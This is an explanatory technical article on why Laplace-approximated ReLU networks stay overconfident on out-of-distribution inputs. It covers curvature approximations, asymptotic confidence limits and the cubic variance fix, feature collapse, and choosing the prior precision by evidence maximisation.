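# Why Laplace-approximated neural networks stay overconfident on outliers, and whether out-of-distribution penalties correct it

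## What does a Laplace approximation add to a trained network?

A neural network classifier turns any input of the right shape, such as a photograph, into one probability per class, even if the input belongs to none of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, or outliers, and a high probability on them is a form of overconfidence.

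Neural networks are overconfident on outliers partly because ordinary training ends with a single set of weights. Many other settings would have fitted the training data almost as well, but might give different predictions on outliers. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over all of these settings, weighting each by its posterior probability (its probability given the training data). Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of realistic size, so the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The idea goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the modern versions and introduced a software library for them. The prior precision α largely determines how much uncertainty the method adds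 on outliers, and there are several competing ways to choose it.

### From training to a Gaussian

Standard training looks for the weights w that minimise a sum of two terms:

L(w) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) + (α/2)‖w‖²

The first is the log-loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label yₙ of training input xₙ. The second is weight decay, which penalises large weights. In Bayesian terms, the log-loss is the negative log of the likelihood, and weight decay is, up to a constant, the negative log of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α. Minimising L therefore finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate and written ŵ below. A large prior precision α means a strong prior belief that the weights lie near zero.

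To get from the peak to a distribution, expand L to second order around ŵ. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the first-order term drops out:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ(H + αI)(w − ŵ)

Here H is the curvature, the second derivative of the log-loss in the weights, and αI is the second derivative of the weight decay term. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. Its mean is ŵ and its covariance is

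Σ = (H + αI)⁻¹

which is the form that Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, take as their starting point. Along a direction in which the data loss has curvature h, the variance is 1/(h + α). With α = 1, a direction of curvature 99 gets a variance of 0.01, and a direction of curvature zero, about which the training data carry no information, gets a variance of 1. Raising α to 10 barely moves the first figure (to 0.009) and cuts the second to 0.1. So α matters most where the data matter least.

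The Gaussian describes the posterior only near one peak, but a network's true posterior may well have many peaks, including lopsided ones. The Gaussian's centre is usually approximate too. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026), like much applied work, uses pretrained weights in place of the MAP estimate.

### What the cheaper versions keep and drop

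For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries and is too large to invert. Practical versions simplify H, usually in more than one way.

Nearly all of them begin with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. The exact second derivative of the log-loss has two parts. One combines the network's first derivatives in its weights, the Jacobian J, with the curvature of the loss in the network's outputs. The other multiplies the network's own second derivatives by the residuals, the gaps between predictions and labels. Gauss-Newton keeps the first part only:

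H ≈ Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ)

where Λₙ is the loss curvature at the output for training example n (for two classes it is p(1 − p), with p the predicted probability). Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, note that this matrix never has negative curvature in any direction. The exact one can, and then it may not define a Gaussian at all. They also ask when the missing part really is zero. That happens if the network predicts every training label perfectly, which is neither realistic nor desirable, or if the network is linear in its weights. On their reading, then, Gauss-Newton quietly swaps the network for a linear approximation to it around ŵ. This turns out to matter for prediction.

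The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the exact one, so most versions also simplify its structure. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) treats weights in different layers as independent. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, assuming that inputs and gradients are independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means storing two million numbers instead of a trillion. Ritter, Botev and Barber, in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, used this structure to fit a Laplace approximation without changing how the network is trained. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that KFAC is hard to implement correctly, though the intuition is easy. One common shortcut adds √α to the diagonal of each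 factor instead of adding αI to their product. Multiplying the factors then gives αI plus extra cross terms, which make the posterior narrower than the formula gives. Immer and colleagues avoid this by decomposing the factors into eigenvectors and adding α exactly.

The diagonal version keeps only one variance per weight and drops every correlation. It takes the least compute of the versions that cover all the weights, but Daxberger and colleagues advise against it because it generally did significantly worse than KFAC. The difference was less clear when they tested how well a small convolutional network for clothing images separated clothing from handwritten characters. They measured this with AUROC, defined below, on which 0.5 is chance. Over three training runs, the diagonal version scored 0.832, KFAC 0.836 and the full Gauss-Newton matrix 0.876. KFAC matched the full matrix on accuracy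 in half the prediction time, but had little of its advantage on outliers.

Last-layer Laplace fits the Gaussian only to the final linear layer and leaves all earlier layers fixed at their MAP values, so it ignores uncertainty about the features those layers compute. Two of the approximations become exact because the outputs are linear in the last layer's weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix equals the true curvature, and Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, point out that the network needs no linearising either. Last-layer Laplace also adds little prediction time. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed predictions on the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The plain network took 1.2 seconds and last-layer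 Laplace took 1.7, while diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions over all layers, which averaged 20 sampled networks, took 100 and 151. Daxberger and colleagues made last-layer Laplace with KFAC the default in their library, partly for speed and partly because it tended to underfit less than the all-layer versions.

### From weights to a confidence

Drawing sets of weights from the Gaussian and averaging the network's predictions can give very poor results when the Gaussian is a Gauss-Newton posterior over all layers. Immer and colleagues show why on a toy problem with two weights, where the label switches from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. The true posterior is skewed and the Gaussian is symmetric, so some draws land in regions with almost no probability under the true posterior, and a few of those give very wrong predictions. Predictions from the linearised network with the same Gaussian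 closely matched those from a long simulation of the true posterior.

The linearised network is

f(x, w) ≈ f(x) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where f(x) is the trained network's logit, the raw score that a final function turns into a probability. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the logit now has mean f(x) and variance

v(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

The mean is the trained network's original output. The Laplace approximation adds only v(x), which varies with the input because the Jacobian does.

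For two classes, the sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) converts a logit to a probability, and the prediction is the average of σ(a) over the Gaussian. That integral has no closed form. The standard way round it, set out in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), is to swap the sigmoid for the probit function Φ, the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, which has almost the same S-shape. Stretching Φ so that the slopes agree at zero gives σ(a) ≈ Φ(a√(π/8)). Now Φ(ca) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z falls below ca. If a is itself Gaussian with mean f and variance v, then Z − ca is Gaussian with mean −cf and variance 1 + c²v, and the chance that it is negative is Φ(cf/√(1 + c²v)). Putting c² = π/8 and changing back to the sigmoid gives

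confidence ≈ σ( |f| / √(1 + πv/8) )

A little uncertainty in the weights barely lowers the confidence when the logit is large. For a logit of 4, the formula with v = 0 returns the trained network's own confidence, 98.2%. With v = 1 the divisor is 1.18 and the confidence is 96.7%. With v = 16 the divisor is 2.70 and the confidence is 81.5%. Lowering the confidence to 60% takes a variance of about 245, which is a standard deviation nearly four times the logit.

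The divisor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the logit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the two-class decision boundary therefore stays where training put it and accuracy does not drop. This guarantee does not hold for more than two classes. The usual extension ignores correlations between logits and divides each class's logit by its own factor, and unequal factors can in principle change the ranking of the classes.

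### Changing α after training

Under a strict Bayesian reading, the weight decay used in training fixes α. In practice, people treat the two as separate. Daxberger and colleagues describe training and fitting the Gaussian as independent steps, each with its own α, and Kristiadi and colleagues observe that this helps anyone who has downloaded a network without its training settings. Changing α after training also takes little compute, because H does not depend on α once ŵ is fixed. The software library in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the curvature once and returns the posterior as a function of α, so trying a new value requires no retraining.

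Confidence in the earlier example depends strongly on α. If the input's Jacobian has length 4 and points along a direction in which the training data impose no curvature, then v = 16/α. With the weights and logit unchanged, confidence is 81.5% at α = 1 and 96.7% at α = 16, and it approaches the trained network's 98.2% as α grows without limit.

Retuning α after training has a drawback in principle. ŵ is the peak of the posterior under the old α, so the Gaussian is no longer centred exactly on the peak of the posterior it is meant to describe. A value of α also means little apart from the particular weights it was chosen for. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every prediction the same. Pal and Rai show that the Laplace variance still changes, because the curvature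 rescales with the weights and αI does not.

One can choose α to maximise either the probability of held-out labels or the evidence (the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior). The criterion can also include a reward for low confidence on a set of outliers.

### Measuring the result

Confidence here means the largest class probability, and mean confidence is its average over a set of inputs. Two other measures compare probabilities with labels. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the log-loss on test data. The loss is 0.1 when the correct label received a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it received 0.01. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a bin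 holds 100 predictions at 80% confidence and 70 are correct, its gap is 0.10.

NLL and ECE both need a correct label, and an image of noise has none. A network can score very well on both metrics on its test set and still assign 99% confidence to noise. For outliers, researchers therefore report mean confidence together with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that, with confidence as the score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

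AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can stay the same when their mean changes. The two-class example below has three familiar inputs and three outliers. In the middle column, every input has the same logit variance, about 7.6, which halves every logit. In the last column, only the outliers have this variance.

| | Trained network | Same variance everywhere | Variance on outliers only |
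|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 | 0.91, 0.81, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 |
| Outliers | 0.97, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Mean confidence on outliers | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Mean confidence on outliers falls by the same amount in both cases. In the middle column, confidence on the familiar inputs also falls, and a familiar input still gets higher confidence than an outlier in six of the nine possible pairs, as before. In the last column, it does so in eight pairs.

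Real experiments have produced results close to those in the middle column. Kristiadi and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, to a two-class photograph network and tested it on noise images scaled up a hundredfold. Mean confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 97.6%, and AUROC stayed at 0.113, far worse than chance. Daxberger and colleagues applied Laplace approximations to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on much milder outliers, images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. Their most shift-robust last-layer version cut mean confidence on those images from 79.3% to 59.0%, while AUROC went from 0.901 to 0.902. A network can also have high confidence on outliers and still separate them well from familiar inputs. On uniform noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had a mean confidence of 83% and an AUROC of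 0.99.

The right measure depends on how the output is used. For calculating expected loss, 59% confidence is better than 79% on an image that fits no class. But sending the least confident inputs to a human reviewer would catch about as many of the CIFAR-100 images with the plain network as with the Laplace approximation.

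## Why can the network stay confident far from its training data?

Scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for the usual kinds of trained network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). A Laplace approximation brings the limit below 100%, though sometimes only slightly. Neither result shows how confident a network is on an outlier of ordinary size, such as a photograph from another dataset.

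### What happens when an input is scaled up

When the set of ReLU units that are on (passing their signal) is fixed, the network's remaining operations are linear maps and added constants, which combine into a single linear map plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues note that this also holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, and max or average pooling.

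A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the effect:

f(x) = 3·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2) − 1

The logit's slope is 0 below x = 0, 3 between 0 and 2, and 4 above 2. The logit is 2 at x = 1, 5 at x = 2, and 9 at x = 3, which gives confidences of 88%, 99.3%, and 99.99%. Because the slope never changes again after x = 2, the logit keeps rising by 4 per unit of x indefinitely, even if every training input was below x = 3.

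With more inputs, we can follow the point δx along a ray from the origin through an input x as the scale factor δ grows. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, the logit of class k is δ(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the slopes for that class and aₖ is a constant. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest vₖ·x and every other logit grows linearly with δ, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1.

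The theorem fails if two classes have identical slopes in the outer region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network. It also excludes inputs with exact ties for the largest vₖ·x, hence the words "almost any input". Temperature scaling does not prevent the overconfidence, because the gaps still grow without limit after being divided by a constant. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose features fade with distance from the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

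Scaling an input by a modest factor can be enough to produce high confidence. In 10,000 trials per network, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range of 0 to 1. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images. But when Hein and colleagues projected the scaled noise back into the permitted range, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the results.

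### What uncertainty about the weights changes

Kristiadi and colleagues worked out what happens to this limit when the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. Their analysis covers binary classification and starts from the formula in the previous section, which divides the logit f by √(1 + πv/8).

In the outer region, the logit is δa plus a constant, where a is the slope along the ray. The Jacobian is also linear in δ, since it consists of the derivatives of that same expression in the weights. The logit's variance v therefore grows as bδ², where b is the variance of the slope under the Gaussian. For large δ the constants stop mattering:

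confidence ≈ σ( |a|δ / √(1 + πbδ²/8) ) → σ( |a| / √(πb/8) )

The logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to δ, so δ cancels in their ratio. The limit is below 1 whenever b is positive, but it can be almost anywhere between one half and 1. With a slope of 4, it is 0.998 for b = 1, 0.83 for b = 16 and 0.65 for b = 100.

When δ is huge, any one set of weights drawn from the Gaussian gives a probability close to 0 or 1, depending only on the sign of its slope. The average over all draws is then the probability that the slope has the same sign as the trained slope. For a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 16, that probability is 84%, close to the formula's 83%. For variance 1 it is 99.997%, so the formula's 99.8% is, if anything, too low. Confidence far from the training data therefore depends on the posterior probability of the slope's sign and no longer on distance.

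Confidence may even rise with distance from the training data. In a network without bias terms, the logit and the Jacobian are exactly proportional to δ, so the ratio in the formula increases with δ. With a = 4 and b = 1, confidence is 96.7% at δ = 1 and approaches 99.8% as δ grows, so in this case the Laplace approximation limits the rise but does not reverse it.

The two main theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues replace the limit for one particular input with an upper bound that holds for all of them. For last-layer Laplace the bound is

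limit ≤ σ( ‖ŵ‖ / √(π λmin(Σ)/8) )

where ŵ holds the last layer's weights and λmin(Σ) is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. The bound for all layers has the same form, with the slopes of the outer region in place of ŵ and an extra factor for how strongly those slopes depend on the weights. Both can be very loose, because the smallest variance belongs to the direction that the training data determine best. If that variance is 0.01 and ŵ has length 1, the theorem guarantees only that far-away confidence stays below 0.9999999. Nor does the proof extend to more classes, and in the ten-class digit experiment of Kristiadi and colleagues, last-layer Laplace left mean confidence on far-away noise at 99.9%.

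Other ways of averaging over networks have a similar limit. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied ensembles of separately trained ReLU networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off. They scaled up a single input feature instead of the whole input. If that feature has a non-zero effect on every logit in the outer region, as they assumed, uncertainty settles at a fixed level, whether measured by the top probability, the entropy of the averaged prediction or the disagreement between networks. In the two-class case, each network's predicted probability for a class approaches 0 or 1. If 17 of 20 networks favour the same class, confidence therefore tends to 85%, however extreme the feature becomes. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result carries over to GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU.

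### Why α cannot simply be made tiny

Because confidence far from the training data depends on the variance, an obvious way to reduce it is to widen the Gaussian by lowering α. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any input, lowering α either lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged, and that confidence approaches the trained network's own value as α grows without limit.

At the other end, the curvature H can stop the fall. Even as α approaches zero, the variance in a direction of curvature h cannot exceed 1/h. Where every direction has some curvature, v(x) approaches a finite value of at least ‖J‖²/λmax(H), with λmax(H) the largest curvature, so

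limit as α → 0 ≤ σ( |f| / √(1 + π‖J‖²/(8 λmax(H))) )

(The printed proposition multiplies by λmax(H), but its proof divides by it.) But if the input's Jacobian has a component in a direction of zero curvature, the variance grows as 1/α and confidence falls all the way to 50%.

A tiny α would therefore remove much of the overconfidence on outliers, but it would also make the network underconfident on familiar inputs, because their Jacobians usually have some component in poorly determined directions. The outlier in the earlier α example has a logit of 4 and a Jacobian of length 4 in a direction of zero curvature. A familiar input might have the same logit and Jacobian length, but with nine tenths of the squared length in a direction of curvature 99 and one tenth in the same zero-curvature direction as the outlier.

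| α | Confidence on the familiar input | Confidence on the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 81.5% |
| 0.1 | 81.4% | 62.3% |
| 0.01 | 62.3% | 54.0% |

If the network is right about 98% of familiar inputs like this one, α = 0.01 gives it far too little confidence in them. The difference in confidence between the two inputs is also larger at α = 0.1 than at either end of the table. Any choice of α involves this kind of compromise. Kristiadi and colleagues object to tuning α on held-out labels alone because those labels belong to inputs close to the training data.

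### A variance that outgrows the logit

Far from the training data, confidence settles at a constant because the variance grows only with the square of the distance δ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last kink, no more units switch on, and the variance from those already on grows as δ².

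Their remedy is to add a random function made of infinitely many ReLU units, with kinks spread evenly along each input axis. At a distance x from the origin, all the units with kinks at c < x are on, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². The total is

s ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s x³/3

where s is a scale that the user tunes. The variance is cubic because moving outwards keeps switching on new units. Kristiadi and colleagues mirror the construction for negative values and average it over the input dimensions. The added function has mean zero, and its variance is negligible near the origin, where they centre the training data. In practice one therefore adds a single term to v(x), leaves the logit alone and does not retrain the network.

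The logit still grows as δ, but its standard deviation now grows as δ^1.5, so their ratio shrinks as 1/√δ. Confidence therefore tends to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The proof covers any number of classes, but it relies on the linearised network and the probit approximation. The table continues the example with a = 4 and b = 1, and its last column adds 0.01δ³ to the variance.

| Scale factor δ | Trained network | Laplace | Laplace with cubic term |
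|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 65.4% |

Because the coefficient is so small, the correction becomes noticeable only far from the training data. A larger coefficient makes it noticeable closer to the data but also adds more variance to familiar inputs. In tests on four image datasets, Kristiadi and colleagues found that the extended networks reached uniform confidence at small scale factors, with no pronounced effect on confidence in the original images. Last-layer Laplace alone never quite reached uniform confidence, and the gap was largest on handwritten digits.

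The cubic term adds very little variance close to the data. Because it depends on distance from the centre of the training data, an outlier that resembles the average training image also gets almost no extra variance. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore built a second version that adds the same kind of term at every hidden layer, where an outlier may stand out more than in the raw pixels. They compared it with plain last-layer Laplace on five outlier sets per network, measuring the false positive rate of outlier detection at a true positive rate of 95% (lower is better). With the scales tuned on held-out labels, the rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for the digit network, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10.

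Adding a reward for uncertainty on synthetic noise images to the tuning lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the noise with small ImageNet photographs, which lie closer to the training data, detection improved again and calibration worsened again. Their explanation is that a single scale per layer cannot give outliers a high variance and nearby training images a low one. Tuning α has the same limitation.

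### Outliers close to the training data

Kristiadi and colleagues titled their first 2020 paper "Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks". The theory supports "even just a bit", since a Gaussian over the last layer is enough to keep confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. But "fixes" is too strong, because the same three authors write in the infinite-feature paper that Bayesian ReLU networks can still be overconfident there.

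Even if confidence became uniform in the limit, that would not guarantee low confidence on near outliers. A CIFAR-100 photograph shown to a CIFAR-10 network has ordinary pixel values. It lies at δ = 1, and the ray through it may cross many more regions before reaching the outermost one. The network's confidence depends on the logit and the variance at that point, and the limit theorems don't guarantee that the variance is larger there than on a familiar photograph.

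Last-layer Laplace has a particular weakness here. Write φ(x) for the features that the earlier layers compute from x. The variance is then

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

which depends on the input only through its features. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs by the shape of the ears and muzzle and ignores everything else. A fox could then end up with nearly the same features as some of the training dogs. If the features match exactly, so do the logit, the variance and the confidence. Lowering α cannot separate the fox from those dogs, because it changes both confidences by the same amount.

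Researchers call this overlap feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it for Gaussian processes that take a network's features as input. These are confident on anything that resembles the training data in feature space, and the paper argues that their training objective directly encourages the overlap. A test for feature collapse is to fit a density to the training features and compare the densities of familiar inputs and outliers. If the two sets of densities do not overlap, no outlier has the same features as a familiar input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports overlapping densities in an ordinary feature space and no overlap in one regularised during training. Such regularisation requires control over training, whereas much of the appeal of a Laplace approximation is that it works on a network that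 is already trained.

In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on last-layer Laplace directly. They used synthetic regression problems, in which a network predicts a number with an interval around it, and a wider interval means lower confidence. One set of outliers was far from the training data in both the raw inputs and the learned features. A second set was far away in the raw inputs but within the usual range in the features. They compared the Laplace intervals with intervals from the same network without the Laplace term. Both methods aimed to contain the true value 90% of the time.

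| | Familiar inputs | Outliers visible in the features | Outliers hidden in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data, raw inputs | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Distance to training data, features | 3.2 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Interval width relative to no Laplace term | 0.98 | 2.51 | 1.04 |
| True value inside interval, no Laplace term | 90% | 19% | 41% |
| True value inside interval, with Laplace term | 90% | 39% | 43% |

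The hidden outliers were nearly as far from the training inputs as the visible ones, yet the Laplace term widened their intervals by only 4%. Kim and colleagues defined the hidden outliers by their ordinary-looking features, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often real outliers have such features. Even for the visible outliers, the wider intervals contained the true value less than half as often as intended.

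A Gaussian over all layers can in principle give different variances to two inputs with the same final features, because the derivative of the logit with respect to the first layer's weights contains the input itself. But a fuller treatment of the weights may not be enough. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, avoided the approximation by studying infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. For common architectures, the resulting uncertainty did not reflect where the training inputs lay, and results from finite networks were consistent with this. D'Angelo and Henning trace the problem to the prior over functions that an architecture and its weight prior imply. If they are right, a more accurate posterior could still be confident on a near outlier.

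## How does evidence maximisation choose the prior precision, and what can it not see?

Each value of the prior precision α defines a population of networks whose weights are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/α. The evidence is the probability that a network drawn at random from this population would produce exactly the training labels. If α is very large, all the weights are near zero and every network gives each class about the same probability. If α is very small, most networks have huge weights and are confidently wrong. The evidence peaks in between, and evidence maximisation picks the α at the peak. This method requires no validation data, and Daxberger and colleagues made it the default in their library.

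*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) set out the method for curve fitting and credited it to Gull and Skilling, who worked on image reconstruction. *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, also by MacKay, extended the method to classifiers and used it to choose the strength of weight decay.

### The evidence term by term

The evidence is an integral over all possible weights:

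p(labels | α) = ∫ p(labels | w) p(w | α) dw

The integrand equals exp(−L(w)), where L is the training loss, times the prior's normalising constant (α/2π)^(D/2), where D is the number of weights. Replacing L with its quadratic expansion around ŵ leaves a Gaussian integral. The factors of 2π cancel, and the logarithm is

log evidence ≈ log p(labels | ŵ) − ½ log det(H + αI) + (D/2) log α − (α/2)‖ŵ‖²

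Pal and Rai start from the same four terms. The first, the fit to the training labels, no longer depends on α once training has fixed ŵ. The last favours a small α, more strongly when the trained weights are larger.

The two middle terms are easier to understand together. The determinant is the product of hᵢ + α over the D principal directions of H, where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i. The two terms therefore add up to

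½ Σᵢ log( α / (hᵢ + α) )

Each fraction is the posterior variance in one direction divided by the prior variance. Its square root is the share of the prior's width that remains plausible after training, which MacKay calls an Occam factor. A wide prior spreads its probability over many weights that the data then rule out, which lowers the evidence. For a direction of curvature 100, the Occam factor contributes −2.3 to the log evidence at α = 1 and −4.6 at α = 0.01.

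In a direction of zero curvature, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0 for every α. If the log-loss is completely flat in that direction, weight decay shrinks the weight there to zero, so it adds nothing to ‖ŵ‖². Adding any number of such weights to a network would change neither the evidence nor the α that maximises it.

### MacKay's rule

With ŵ and H fixed, setting the derivative of the log evidence to zero gives

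D/α − Σᵢ 1/(hᵢ + α) = ‖ŵ‖²

The left side equals γ/α, where

γ = Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + α)

so the best α satisfies MacKay's rule:

α = γ / ‖ŵ‖²

Each direction adds a number between 0 and 1 to γ. A direction with curvature far above α adds almost 1, and one with curvature far below α adds almost 0. MacKay therefore interprets γ as the effective number of parameters that the data determine well. Because γ itself depends on α, one starts with a guess for α, computes γ, updates α and repeats. The solution is unique because γ/α falls steadily from infinity to zero as α grows.

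Taking the reciprocal of both sides of the rule gives 1/α = ‖ŵ‖²/γ, which is roughly the average squared weight in the determined directions. MacKay describes this as estimating the variance of the Gaussian that the weights came from, using γ effective samples.

In a direction that the data leave undetermined, the posterior variance equals the prior variance, 1/α. Evidence maximisation estimates α from the weights that the data do determine, so the smaller those weights are, the more probability the Laplace approximation puts on the undetermined ones being small too.

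### Two toy last layers

Two small last layers show how much this borrowing can matter. Both use the two-class confidence formula from the first section. The curvature is 100 in every determined direction. Each layer also has one undetermined direction, where the trained weight is zero. Layer A has one determined weight, equal to 3, and layer B has ten, each equal to 0.3. The outlier's feature is 2 for every determined weight and 1 in the undetermined direction, so its logit is 6 in both layers (2 × 3 in A and 10 × 2 × 0.3 in B).

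| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights, ‖ŵ‖² | 9 | 0.9 |
| Effective number of parameters, γ | 1.00 | 9.08 |
| α from MacKay's rule | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| Logit variance from determined directions | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Logit variance from the undetermined direction | 9.01 | 0.10 |
| Confidence on the outlier | 94.3% | 99.6% |

For layer B, starting the iteration at α = 1 gives 11.0, then 10.0, then 10.1. The plain network is 99.8% confident in both cases, so the Laplace approximation hardly changes layer B's prediction. The training data constrain the undetermined weight equally little in both layers. The variance in that direction is about 90 times smaller in B only because B's other weights are smaller. With layer A's α, layer B's confidence would be 94.1%.

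The difference is even larger for distant outliers. As the outlier's features all grow by the same factor, confidence approaches 96.0% in layer A and 99.99992% in layer B.

Suppose more generally that n equal weights together produce this logit. Each weight is then 3/n, and ‖ŵ‖² is 9/n. As long as α stays well below the curvature, γ is close to n and α is close to n²/9. Spreading the same logit over more weights therefore raises α and narrows the posterior in the directions that the data don't constrain. Only experiments can show how often trained networks resemble toy layer B.

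The data do not determine α precisely either. MacKay estimates the standard error of log α as √(2/γ). For layer A this is 1.4, a factor of about four in either direction, and confidence varies from 82% to 98.8% across that range. For layer B it is 0.47, and confidence stays at 99.6% throughout the range. In this example, α looks better supported for the more overconfident layer.

Given this uncertainty, one could average over α exactly instead of picking a single value, as Wolpert pointed out in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*. With MacKay's prior on α, this gives a prior on the weights proportional to ‖w‖^−(D+2). MacKay defends a single value as a good approximation when the evidence has a sharp peak and the posterior changes little across it. This approximation is doubtful for layer A, where γ is about 1, but more plausible for a network with thousands of well-determined directions.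 Averaging over α would not add information about outliers, because it still uses the training labels to weight the values of α.

### Choosing α after or during training

The simplest way to use the evidence is to maximise it over α after training, with ŵ and H fixed. Weber and colleagues note that this takes less computation than tuning α on a measure of predictive quality, since it doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix or computing predictions, though such tuning often gives better predictions.

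MacKay's original procedure also retrained the network with the new α, and repeated both steps until neither the weights nor α changed. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) describes the post-hoc method as a single round of this procedure, not repeated because retraining a modern network several times takes too much compute.

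Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, avoided retraining by updating α while the network trains. Their method, now known as online Laplace, works as follows:

1. Train the weights as usual for one epoch (a full pass through the training data), with weight decay set by the current α.
2. Every few epochs, after an optional initial period, compute the curvature at the current weights and from it the evidence.
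3. Take a number of gradient steps that raise the evidence by changing α, then return to training the weights.

In their larger experiments, they computed the curvature every five to ten epochs and typically took 100 steps each time. These steps need little compute because the curvature stays fixed. With Kronecker-factored curvature, training took about twice as long as a normal run. They also gave each layer its own prior precision, which would be impractical with a grid search. MacKay's rule extends to this case, with a separate γ and squared length for each layer.

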